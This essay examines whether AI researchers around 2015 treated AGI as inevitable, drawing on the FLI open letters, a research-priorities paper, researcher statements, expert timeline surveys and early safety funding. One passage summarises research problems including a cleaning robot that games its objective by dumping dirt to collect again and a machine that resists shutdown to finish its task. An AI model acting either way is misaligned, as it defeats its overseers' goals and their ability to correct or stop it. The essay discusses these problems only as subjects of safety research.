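People with very different views signed the letter. Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time AAAI's magazine reprinted it that winter, and the total on FLI's website later passed 11,000. The reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists the earliest signatories in order. Russell is first, followed by the president of AAAI and the two chairs of its 2008–09 panel. LeCun, who is eleventh, had described questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it," in a remark that Slate Star Codex quotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, among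 the people most worried about superintelligence, also signed. FLI wanted wide support and worded the letter to get it. Because the letter suited both LeCun and Yudkowsky, it is strong evidence that safety research had become respectable but very weak evidence of what AI researchers thought about AGI.

### An argument from uncertainty

AGI appears in a longer paper that came with the letter. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half covers unemployment, liability, privacy, and engineering problems that ordinary AI systems already raised. The long-term half concerns systems that could learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. They began this half by saying that the extra research is worthwhile if the people trying to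 build such systems have a "non-negligible probability" of success in the foreseeable future.

They noted that researchers' estimates of this probability varied widely, but thought few would confidently call it negligible, because similar confident denials had proved wrong in the past. Their examples were Rutherford's "moonshine" and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who in 1956 called interplanetary travel "utter bilge." They compared safety research to home insurance, which a sensible homeowner buys without believing that the house will burn down.

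The reasoning is ordinary expected value, though the drafters didn't write it out. Suppose the research costs C, the probability that people build human-level AI is p, and the research would be worth B if they did. The research is worth funding when

p × B > C.

If B is a thousand times C, then any probability above one in a thousand is enough, so nobody needs to think that AGI is inevitable or even likely. This was a shrewd argument to make to a sceptical profession, because a researcher who put the odds at 5 percent could agree without raising them. It is also hard to reconcile with the strong version of the common account, in which experts took the arrival of advanced AI as settled. The most important research agenda of 2015 was deliberately written not to depend on that assumption.

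The insurance analogy, however, assumes that p is fixed. Homeowners mostly treat the chance of a fire as given when they choose a policy. But p is the chance that AI researchers will succeed at something they are trying to do, and people could act to lower it, just as a homeowner can reduce the risk of fire by not smoking in bed. If a small probability of catastrophe justifies a modest investment in making AGI safe, it seems to justify a modest investment in finding out how to delay AGI, or whether to build it at all. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave no reason to treat these investments differently. They took p as fixed and worked on B.

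Their long-term research topics follow from that. One problem is how to verify a system that rewrites itself. Engineers would like to prove that each new version will behave as intended, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly establish the reliability of another system like itself. Another problem is specifying what people want. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can do very well by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, and mistakes like this get more serious as systems become more capable. A third problem is that a machine pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then finish the task. The drafters wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people shut them down or change their goals.

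These serious problems all arise after somebody has decided to build the machine. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" summarised the problem of control as an engineer's question: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

### What FLI said about certainty

FLI hedged similarly elsewhere. Its October *AI FAQ* said "We don't know when (or even if)" machines would reach human-level ability at every cognitive task, and added that most AI researchers at the conference put the odds of this happening this century above 50 percent. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed among the classic questions "When, if ever, will machines outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks?"

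But Tegmark ended the same short essay without an "if ever," writing that the arrival of machines that truly think "will be the most important event in human history" and that running toward it unprepared would be stupid. He probably didn't intend to change his position, and "will be" is a natural way to write about an event one is asking people to imagine. Still, a reader could finish the essay presuming that such machines were inevitable, a presumption Tegmark had disclaimed near the beginning.

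Tegmark also listed eight views that he considered distractions from the real problem, including the claims that human-level AI is impossible and that it won't happen in our lifetime. He didn't list the opposite mistake of being too sure that it will. That is understandable, since in January 2015 he was mostly trying to persuade people who didn't take the subject seriously.

FLI later corrected the imbalance in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page whose current version links to talks from 2017. The first myth it listed was that "we know we'll get superhuman AI this century," and it gave equal weight to the opposite myth, that we know we won't. FLI concluded that "we simply don't know" because "the world's leading experts disagree." It cited surveys of AI researchers, including a poll at the Puerto Rico conference in which the median guess for human-level AI was 2045 but some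 people guessed hundreds of years or more.

This is good evidence that FLI, the organisation at the centre of the shift, did not officially presume that superintelligence was inevitable. The evidence is limited, though, because FLI was denying only that anyone could be sure of a date, and someone certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2400 could agree with all of it.

The page also lists controversies that FLI thought more interesting than the myths. They include whether people should develop lethal autonomous weapons and, "further down the road," whether the reader would like humanity to create superintelligent life and spread it through the cosmos. So FLI did ask whether people should build superintelligence, but it was inviting readers to think about the distant future and did not suggest that a laboratory or a government might have to decide soon.

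### Where bans appear

Around the time of the January letter, FLI also produced *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a much longer list of research topics meant partly to give applicants for its grants ideas. Unlike the shorter priorities paper, it includes direct questions about stopping AI, in its sections on forecasting and policy.

In the forecasting section, the contributors ask how governments might respond to progress toward general AI: "What conditions would make bans or nationalization likely?" They suggest looking at historical examples. They also want to know what sorts of projects governments "monitor, shut down, or nationalize," how likely major governments are to do this to a serious general AI project, and what would make researchers less inclined to work on general AI in the first place. (One suggestion is that the field might become associated with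 ideas people hold in low regard.)

Anyone who wanted to stop AGI would need answers to these questions. But the contributors present a ban as something to predict, alongside the future speed of computer hardware, and do not ask whether it would be a good idea.

The policy section seems a more natural place for that. It opens by praising the recombinant DNA rules that came out of Asilomar, which the contributors credit with helping to keep the field safe "without stifling its progress in any significant way." They then propose six criteria for judging a policy on AI:

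- whether anyone can verify that people are complying
- whether governments can enforce it
- how much it reduces the risk from AI
- whether it avoids stifling desirable technology and other bad consequences
- how likely people are to adopt it
- whether it can adapt as circumstances change

To "shed light on" the fourth criterion, the contributors next ask what happens when governments ban or restrict a kind of technology, and what happens when one country does so while others invest heavily. These questions are reasonable, but they apply equally to the third criterion, since the main reason to ban a dangerous technology is to reduce the danger. By attaching them only to the fourth, the contributors consider the possible drawbacks of a ban without addressing its possible benefit.

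A question's place in such a long list is only weak evidence of its importance to the contributors, because there were dozens of them and they described the result as being at an early stage. They also listed mandatory global regulation among the policies worth studying, and referred readers to Sotala and Yampolskiy's review, which considers relinquishment seriously before rejecting it. Still, the contributors' own goal was fairly clear, since they introduced their last set of questions, on collaboration, by considering what it would take "to build safe general AI of human level and beyond."

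### The ban that FLI did support

In July, at a conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. FLI had "helped organize" the letter, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015), and more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.

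The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) addressed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The letter said militaries could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades," and called for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control.

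This letter was far more direct than the January one. Its signatories said the main question was "whether to start a global AI arms race" or prevent one. They did describe an arms race as "virtually inevitable," but on the condition that a major military power pushed ahead. They argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, spread to every significant military, and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories took this as a reason for governments to act before anyone started, not as a sign that resistance was pointless, much as Joy had reasoned about self-replicating technologies fifteen years earlier. As precedents they cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, and nuclear weapons in space.

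The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), an article supporting the letter, points out that anyone who ignored a ban would have to develop the weapons themselves, because they couldn't buy them, and that conventional forces could still use defensive technologies. On this view, a ban is worth having even if a few people break it.

Six months earlier, in the priorities paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a weapons ban, and whether governments could enforce one in practice. The July letter answers neither question, so many researchers were evidently willing to call for a ban without those answers. Doubts about definition and enforcement therefore can't fully explain why the same circle didn't call for a ban on AGI, or at least for research into such a ban.

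A better explanation is that the weapons were close, while most people thought AGI was not. Another is that a weapons ban would have required the signatories to give up very little. They wrote that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons," whereas building general AI was DeepMind's whole purpose. They also hoped that a ban would protect their field, and warned that if others tarnished it by building weapons, the public might turn against AI and lose its future benefits. The two letters are consistent in this respect, because the people who signed them wanted AI research to continue and to keep its good name.

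### Agreement and dissent among researchers

Outside these documents, individual researchers said a wider variety of things. In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander collected statements from prominent researchers who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. He chose people with strong views, had help from staff at MIRI and FLI, and included remarks made well before 2015, so his list can't establish how common such views were, though it does illustrate how the concerned researchers reasoned. Russell begins the argument on his own website with "AI is likely to succeed." He then says that unconstrained success would bring huge risks and huge benefits, and asks what people can do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. He claims only that success is likely, but he moves straight to preparation without asking whether researchers should try to succeed.

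A few people on the list went further. David McAllester, who had served on the AAAI panel, reportedly wouldn't commit to a date for the singularity but said it "will definitely happen eventually." On his blog he wrote that no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He was certain about whether it would happen but had no idea when, which is a clear example of presuming inevitability. He seems to have held this view well before the conference.

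Others still doubted that human-level AI would happen at all. Selman had helped to organise the conference, and his signature was near the top of the letter. He had told the conference that more of his colleagues saw human-level AI approaching, but that same month he told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying it was a job for a few people. He expected machines to match people at some abilities, such as vision and speech, within 10 or 20 years, but he was much less sure that they would become great programmers or mathematicians. In many problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so adding computing power helps less than outsiders expect, and he thought some of these barriers might be fundamental.

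Sceptics and believers agreed on more than newspapers suggested. LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a couple of bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. He summarised one of the sceptics' main points as "if you start demanding bans on AI research then you are an idiot," and said that he and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed wholeheartedly.

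That is the closest anyone in these sources comes to saying the choice is no longer open. Alexander offered no argument for it, presumably because he didn't expect his readers to disagree. His claim also doesn't depend on advanced AI being inevitable, since a person can think it foolish to ban research on something that is decades away and may never work.

The most quotable statement of the shift came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, a few weeks after the conference. "It's no longer enough to ask 'can we build it?'" wrote Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Now that it looked as though people could, they had to ask how to build it "to provide most benefit." He moved from "can we?" to "how?" without asking "will we?" or "should we?" But "it" refers to the subjects of the surrounding paragraphs, which are automation, self-driving cars and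 autonomous weapons, so the quotation supports the common account less well than it first appears to. Further down, he wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries.

By the end of the year, a critic had forced FLI's leaders to discuss slowing down AI research. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had accused people who worried about AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia." He said it should not even be debatable that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off." Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on December 24 in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They objected that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that researchers' estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from "never" to fairly soon. They wrote that the goal of their movement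 was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation" by keeping AI beneficial. If researchers neglected safety, they said, an accident might damage public confidence and slow the field down anyway.

They were answering an insult, so they had every reason to distance themselves as far as possible from the Luddites. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the same position when it wasn't under attack. Its undated page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and says the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter." This is a judgment about strategy, since FLI would hardly have needed to recommend against impeding the technology if it had thought that nobody could.

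## What surveys of researchers show about "whether" and "when"

Surveys can, at least in principle, show how many AI researchers expected advanced AI and how sure they were, which signatures and quotations can't. Finding out whether opinion shifted around 2015 would have required asking similar researchers the same question before and after that year, and letting them answer "never" both times. Nobody seems to have done this. Pollsters asked different groups about different milestones and offered different answers, so some apparent changes of opinion are probably due to those differences.

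### Polls before 2015

In the earliest known poll, from 1972, most computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 50 years. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the poll, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint his figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They label the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. On that reading, 37 of 62 respondents, or 60 percent, expected human-level intelligence within 50 years, which is almost exactly the share Muehlhauser gives. The other 25 may include some who thought it would never come, because Michie's longest category was "more than 50 years" and there was no separate option for "never."

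A 2006 poll is the best evidence that many AI researchers once doubted whether machines would ever fully simulate human intelligence. Dartmouth College held a conference that year, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience to vote on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence." Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41 percent) chose "never," another 50 chose "more than 50 years," and 23 expected it sooner.

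The audience included every surviving participant of the 1956 workshop, graduate students and a few theoreticians. But "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a very demanding phrase, and some voters may have taken it to include consciousness or a sense of humour. The share answering "never" fell to 21 percent on a different question, about when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Voters were also judging whether such machines were possible, and weren't asked whether people would choose to build them or should.

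In 2009 Seth Baum and two colleagues questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI, on paper and without anonymity. The group estimated a 50 percent chance that a machine could pass a third-grade exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (conversing well enough to seem human) by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled a conference in Oxford and received 35 replies, a 41 percent response rate. The respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to answer "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress," so pollsters were already setting aside some of the ways AI might fail to arrive.

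Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, partly to supply data for *Superintelligence*. They approached 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31 percent). The response rate was 65 percent among attendees of two conferences on AGI and its risks, 49 percent among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 percent among the 100 most-cited AI researchers and 10 percent among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom set a fairly low bar for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had to match a typical person in most professions. They asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, or tick "never."

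The median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The most-cited researchers gave a somewhat later median for the 50 percent chance, 2050. Seven people (4.1 percent) answered "never" for a 50 percent chance, and 28 (16.5 percent) did so for a 90 percent chance. The second group could include people who thought HLMI was probable but would never be nearly certain. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the results look slightly earlier than they should.

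The "never" box may not have captured every doubter either. In an earlier question about which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8 percent of respondents, or around 30 people, selected "no method will ever contribute to this aim." Only seven ticked "never" for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, so some of the 30 must have given a date despite their earlier answer or skipped the question.

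The share answering "never" was much lower in the 2012–2013 poll than in the 2006 one, which would place the drop before Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference, but the two polls aren't very comparable. Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is a much lower bar than simulating every aspect of intelligence, and the largest group of respondents in 2012 and 2013 had attended a conference on AGI or its risks. Some doubters also declined to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing people expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle much.

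### The polls of 2016 and after

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, arranged the simplest of the later polls. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI emailed 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016, and 80 replied (41 percent). Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, and 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years. The other 25 percent chose "never," still rejecting the question's premise more than a year after the Puerto Rico conference.

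AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran a much more detailed survey that May and June, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. The survey defined HLMI more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The respondents' combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, the organisations behind the events of 2015, supported the survey, which is the best-known evidence of what researchers believed afterwards.

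Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 responses in 2022 (a 17 percent response rate) and 2,778 in 2023 (15 percent), when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six.

| Poll | Replies | Response rate | Milestone | "Never" as an option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | not recorded | adult human-level intelligence | no | about 60% within 50 years |
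| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | not recorded | every aspect of human intelligence | yes | 41% "never" |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | unknown | passing the Turing test | none recorded | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 41% | human-level machine intelligence | none recorded | 50% chance by 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | most professions, as well as a typical human | yes | 50% chance by 2040 |
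| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | superintelligence | yes | 25% "never" |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | every task, better and more cheaply | no separate box | 50% chance by 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | same as 2016 | no separate box | 50% chance by 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | same as 2016 | no separate box | 50% chance by 2047 |

Nothing here suggests that researchers' forecasts moved closer around 2015. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace found a median of 2057 for the version of her question most like those in earlier polls. The earlier polls she knew of had ranged from 2035 to 2050. She found this surprising, given the progress in machine learning in between, though her stricter definition probably explains part of the difference. The poll that FLI reported from the Puerto Rico conference had a median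 guess of 2045, which is within the earlier range. At least on dates, the attendees' views seem to have been fairly typical of people who answered such polls.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023 it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and governments had begun to discuss regulating AI. If researchers' expectations about "when" had a turning point, it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

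Attitudes to safety research did change in the years after 2015. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, and then to 70 percent. This fits the narrower shift that Conn described, in worry about safety, but suggests that the shift was far from complete in 2016. That year, Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Many machine learning researchers apparently accepted that the problem was real but did not think it was urgent. Seventy percent agreed that it was at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, including 22 percent who thought it *much* less valuable.

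### What Etzioni's poll showed

Etzioni published his results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity." He had criticized Bostrom for relying on opinion surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and he offered his own poll as a correction. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon," so he added the 67.5 percent who chose that answer to the 25 percent who chose "never." By that count, 92.5 percent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

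Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked in their survey, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years," and was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys' dates agreed, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI.

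They were clearly right about the headline. A person can expect superintelligence in 2060 and be very worried about it, but respondents couldn't express that worry in answering Etzioni's single question. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article offered "unique data," but didn't defend the inference that superintelligence is safe because it is distant.

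Etzioni's data were useful, though, and Dafoe and Russell had little to say about the quarter of respondents who answered "never." They wrote that he could just as well have used a headline saying that 75 percent of experts consider superintelligent AI "inevitable." They were mocking how freely he had interpreted the numbers, but their version isn't right either. The 75 percent had picked a period in answer to a question beginning "When do you think we will." Someone who puts the odds of superintelligence at 60 percent, and thinks it would take at least 50 years, would reasonably choose "more than 25 years." Etzioni's categories don't separate that person from someone who considers superintelligence inevitable.

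### What the wording assumes

Grace's surveys partly avoid this problem by asking for probabilities, but their questions narrow "whether" in other ways. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," a phrase Grace took verbatim from Müller and Bostrom. It then asks how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI exists to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

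The assumption is sensible if the aim is to learn how hard the technical problem looks. Without it, the answers would mix opinions about machine learning with opinions about nuclear war. But a worldwide decision to stop AI research would be a major disruption to scientific activity too, so respondents who think such a decision likely have to set that belief aside. The wording is a little ambiguous, because a ban on one kind of AI might leave the rest of science alone, and someone who favoured the ban might not call it "negative." Most people would probably still take the instruction to mean that AI research continues.

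Grace and colleagues also defined HLMI by whether it could be built, telling respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." For the survey's narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, a task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year. The questionnaire adds, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." The survey therefore asked mainly when people could build these systems. Anyone who reads the results as a forecast of when people *will* build them has to assume that people will choose to do so once they can.

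The statistical analysis also removes some of the doubt about whether HLMI will arrive. The 2022 questionnaire has blank boxes for numbers of years and no box for "never." Some people typed "never" anyway. The analysts replaced it with the latest year that any other respondent had given in the 2022 survey, and with 100 million years in the 2023 survey. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that eventually rises from zero to 100 percent, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30 percent chance within 40 years and privately believes that the chance will never pass 50 percent. This researcher's curve in the combined forecast still shows HLMI as certain to arrive eventually.

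None of this was new in 2015. Sandberg and Bostrom had asked respondents to assume no catastrophe in 2011, and Müller and Bostrom had used the exact phrase by 2012. If a change in the questions helped to replace "whether" with "when," it came a few years before the events usually credited with the shift. The pollsters had an innocent reason for the change, since they wanted answers they could compare.

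### How much a conditional forecast leaves out

A simple example shows how far a date can mislead when it depends on an assumption like this. Imagine a researcher who believes that if anyone ever builds HLMI, it will take a median of 30 years. For simplicity, let the arrival time be exponential, which means that in each 30-year period there is a one-half chance of arrival, provided it hasn't happened already. The chance of arrival within t years, given that HLMI is ever built, is then

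1 − 2^(−t/30).

Now let p be the researcher's probability that anyone will ever build it. The overall chance of arrival within t years is p times as large:

p × (1 − 2^(−t/30)).

The overall median is the time at which this reaches one half. With p = 0.6, the expression in brackets has to reach 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833. That happens when 2^(−t/30) = 1/6, so t = 30 × log₂6, or about 78 years. The same beliefs therefore give the researcher a conditional median of 30 years and an overall median of about 78 years.

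With p = 0.4 there is no overall median, because the chance of arrival rises toward 40 percent and never reaches 50. The question "in what year will there be a 50 percent chance?" then has no answer except "never." The effect is small for people who are confident that someone will build HLMI. At p = 0.8 the median is 42 years, but at p = 0.51 it is 170. So two researchers could both answer "30 years" to a conditional question while one thinks HLMI is almost certain and the other thinks it will probably never exist.

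(Assuming that science continues isn't quite the same as assuming that someone eventually succeeds, since science might continue and still fail. But both assumptions hide part of the doubt, and they hide it in the same way.)

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel separately whether and when AGI would arrive. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters," people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most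 panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

A newspaper would probably report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050." But if one person held all the experts' median views, that person's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80 percent of one half, or 40 percent. They would reach 50 percent in about 2057. The correction is only about seven years, because the panel is fairly confident that AGI will come. Even so, an 80 percent chance is some way from a presumption of inevitability, and it comes from 2026, after years of rapid progress. (The other 20 percent covers AGI that arrives after 2100 as well as AGI that never arrives.)

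Asking panelists what other panelists will agree on has a drawback, because their answers are partly predictions about colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its description of an earlier result after readers pointed this out.

### Wording and selection

Rewording a question can change the answers more than developments in AI have. In 2016, Grace's team asked some respondents when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and the median answer was in 40 years. The team asked others for the chance of HLMI in 40 years, and the median answer was 30 percent. The answers also differed in 2023, when those to one version of the question put a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years and those to the other put it within 34.

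The gap is larger still for questions about jobs. Some respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then when machines could do every occupation. In 2023 their combined answer for every occupation was 2116, compared with 2047 for people asked about every task, though the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so part of the 69-year gap might come from that assumption. It seems more likely that thinking about particular jobs makes full automation look harder, but the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

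The forecast also depends on who responds. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74. A different mix of respondents could move the headline date by decades, while the date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022.

Critics have also questioned who gets invited and who responds. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's team doesn't sample conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and guessed that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. Grace's data from 2016 partly support her guess. People who responded had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years and had about 2,700 citations, compared with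 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for those who didn't. But neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so this difference probably didn't distort the dates much.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, gives a fuller defence. The invitations describe the topic vaguely, AI Impacts pays respondents, and about 95 percent of people who start the survey finish it. Only 10 percent of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This evidence makes it unlikely that people with a strong interest in AI and worries about it dominated the sample. A milder bias across the whole field is harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic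 about what their field can achieve. People who think AGI is impossible may be less likely to spend their careers in machine learning, and Grace's team samples only people who publish in it.

### Asking directly about inevitability and building

By the 2020s a few surveys had come closer to the questions earlier ones left out. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51 percent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The statement had no time limit, so those who agreed could have expected AGI in five years or in five hundred.

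This is the most direct test of the presumption of inevitability in these surveys, and the result is mixed. Half the respondents, a large share, accepted a very strong statement, but nearly half declined to, nine years after experts had supposedly settled the matter. The share who accepted it may be somewhat inflated, since people tend to agree with statements put in front of them. Grace also criticises the survey's 4 percent response rate. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless believe, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, that it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

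In AAAI's 2025 survey for its report on the future of AI research, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone could hold that view and still be sure that another approach will work. But the result suggests that many researchers who expect AGI think it will require new ideas.

The surveys contain much less on whether people *should* build advanced AI. Grace's questions about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity tell respondents to assume that it "will at some point exist." In 2023, however, her team also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a careful laboratory would lose ground to a careless one by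 slowing down. Thirty-five percent preferred slower progress, including 5 percent who wanted it much slower, while 27 percent preferred the current speed and 39 percent wanted it faster.

The London team asked a similar question without removing the worry about rivals. Four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should. Neither survey offered stopping as an answer to these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) included "We should never build AGI" among the views that experts could choose. None of the earlier results that Müller and Bostrom collected comes from a question like that, so there is no way to tell whether researchers became less willing to consider not building AGI after 2015 or had never been willing.

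## What the funding of 2015 paid for

In 2015, donors had to decide what kinds of AI work deserved money, and they left fairly detailed records. These records are useful because no pollster asked AI researchers that year whether they would consider not building AGI. If presuming that AGI was inevitable had narrowed people's efforts, one would expect generous grants for alignment and very little for research on slowing or stopping AGI development, which is roughly what happened. But policy research received more money than the common account suggests, and the one funder that explained its caution about regulation gave reasons that had little to do with inevitability.

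### Musk's gift and the call for proposals

Musk announced his $10 million gift four days after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI says the letter prompted him to give, though he had been calling AI an existential threat since the previous October and probably didn't need much persuading. MIRI and FHI each ran on about $1 million a year, so the gift would have covered both budgets for four or five years.

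Musk and FLI favoured technical work before they had seen any proposals. On January 15, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that had helped with the conference, announced that most of the money would go to "direct AI technical research" and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI did not invite proposals until a week later.

The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), limited the money to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. FLI said it had not fixed the shares in advance, but very roughly expected to spend 50 percent on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. The sample topics included whether to ban some categories of autonomous weapons, but not whether to ban AGI.

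FLI also offered larger grants, of up to $1.5 million, for research centres, which it wanted to work on AI policy. Applicants would compare policies ranging from industry guidelines to mandatory regulation. FLI expected them to spend most of their effort judging which policies did best against criteria like the six in its survey of research questions, partly by forecasting in detail how AI development would unfold under each policy. A team that wanted to compare a moratorium with other policies could plausibly have applied. FLI referred applicants to the survey, which includes questions about bans, but nothing in the invitation suggested that FLI was hoping for such a proposal.

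About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total. They had to work quickly, because the invitation went out on January 22 and the first deadline was March 1 (Kumar 2016, *Grants Timeline*). On July 1 FLI named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.
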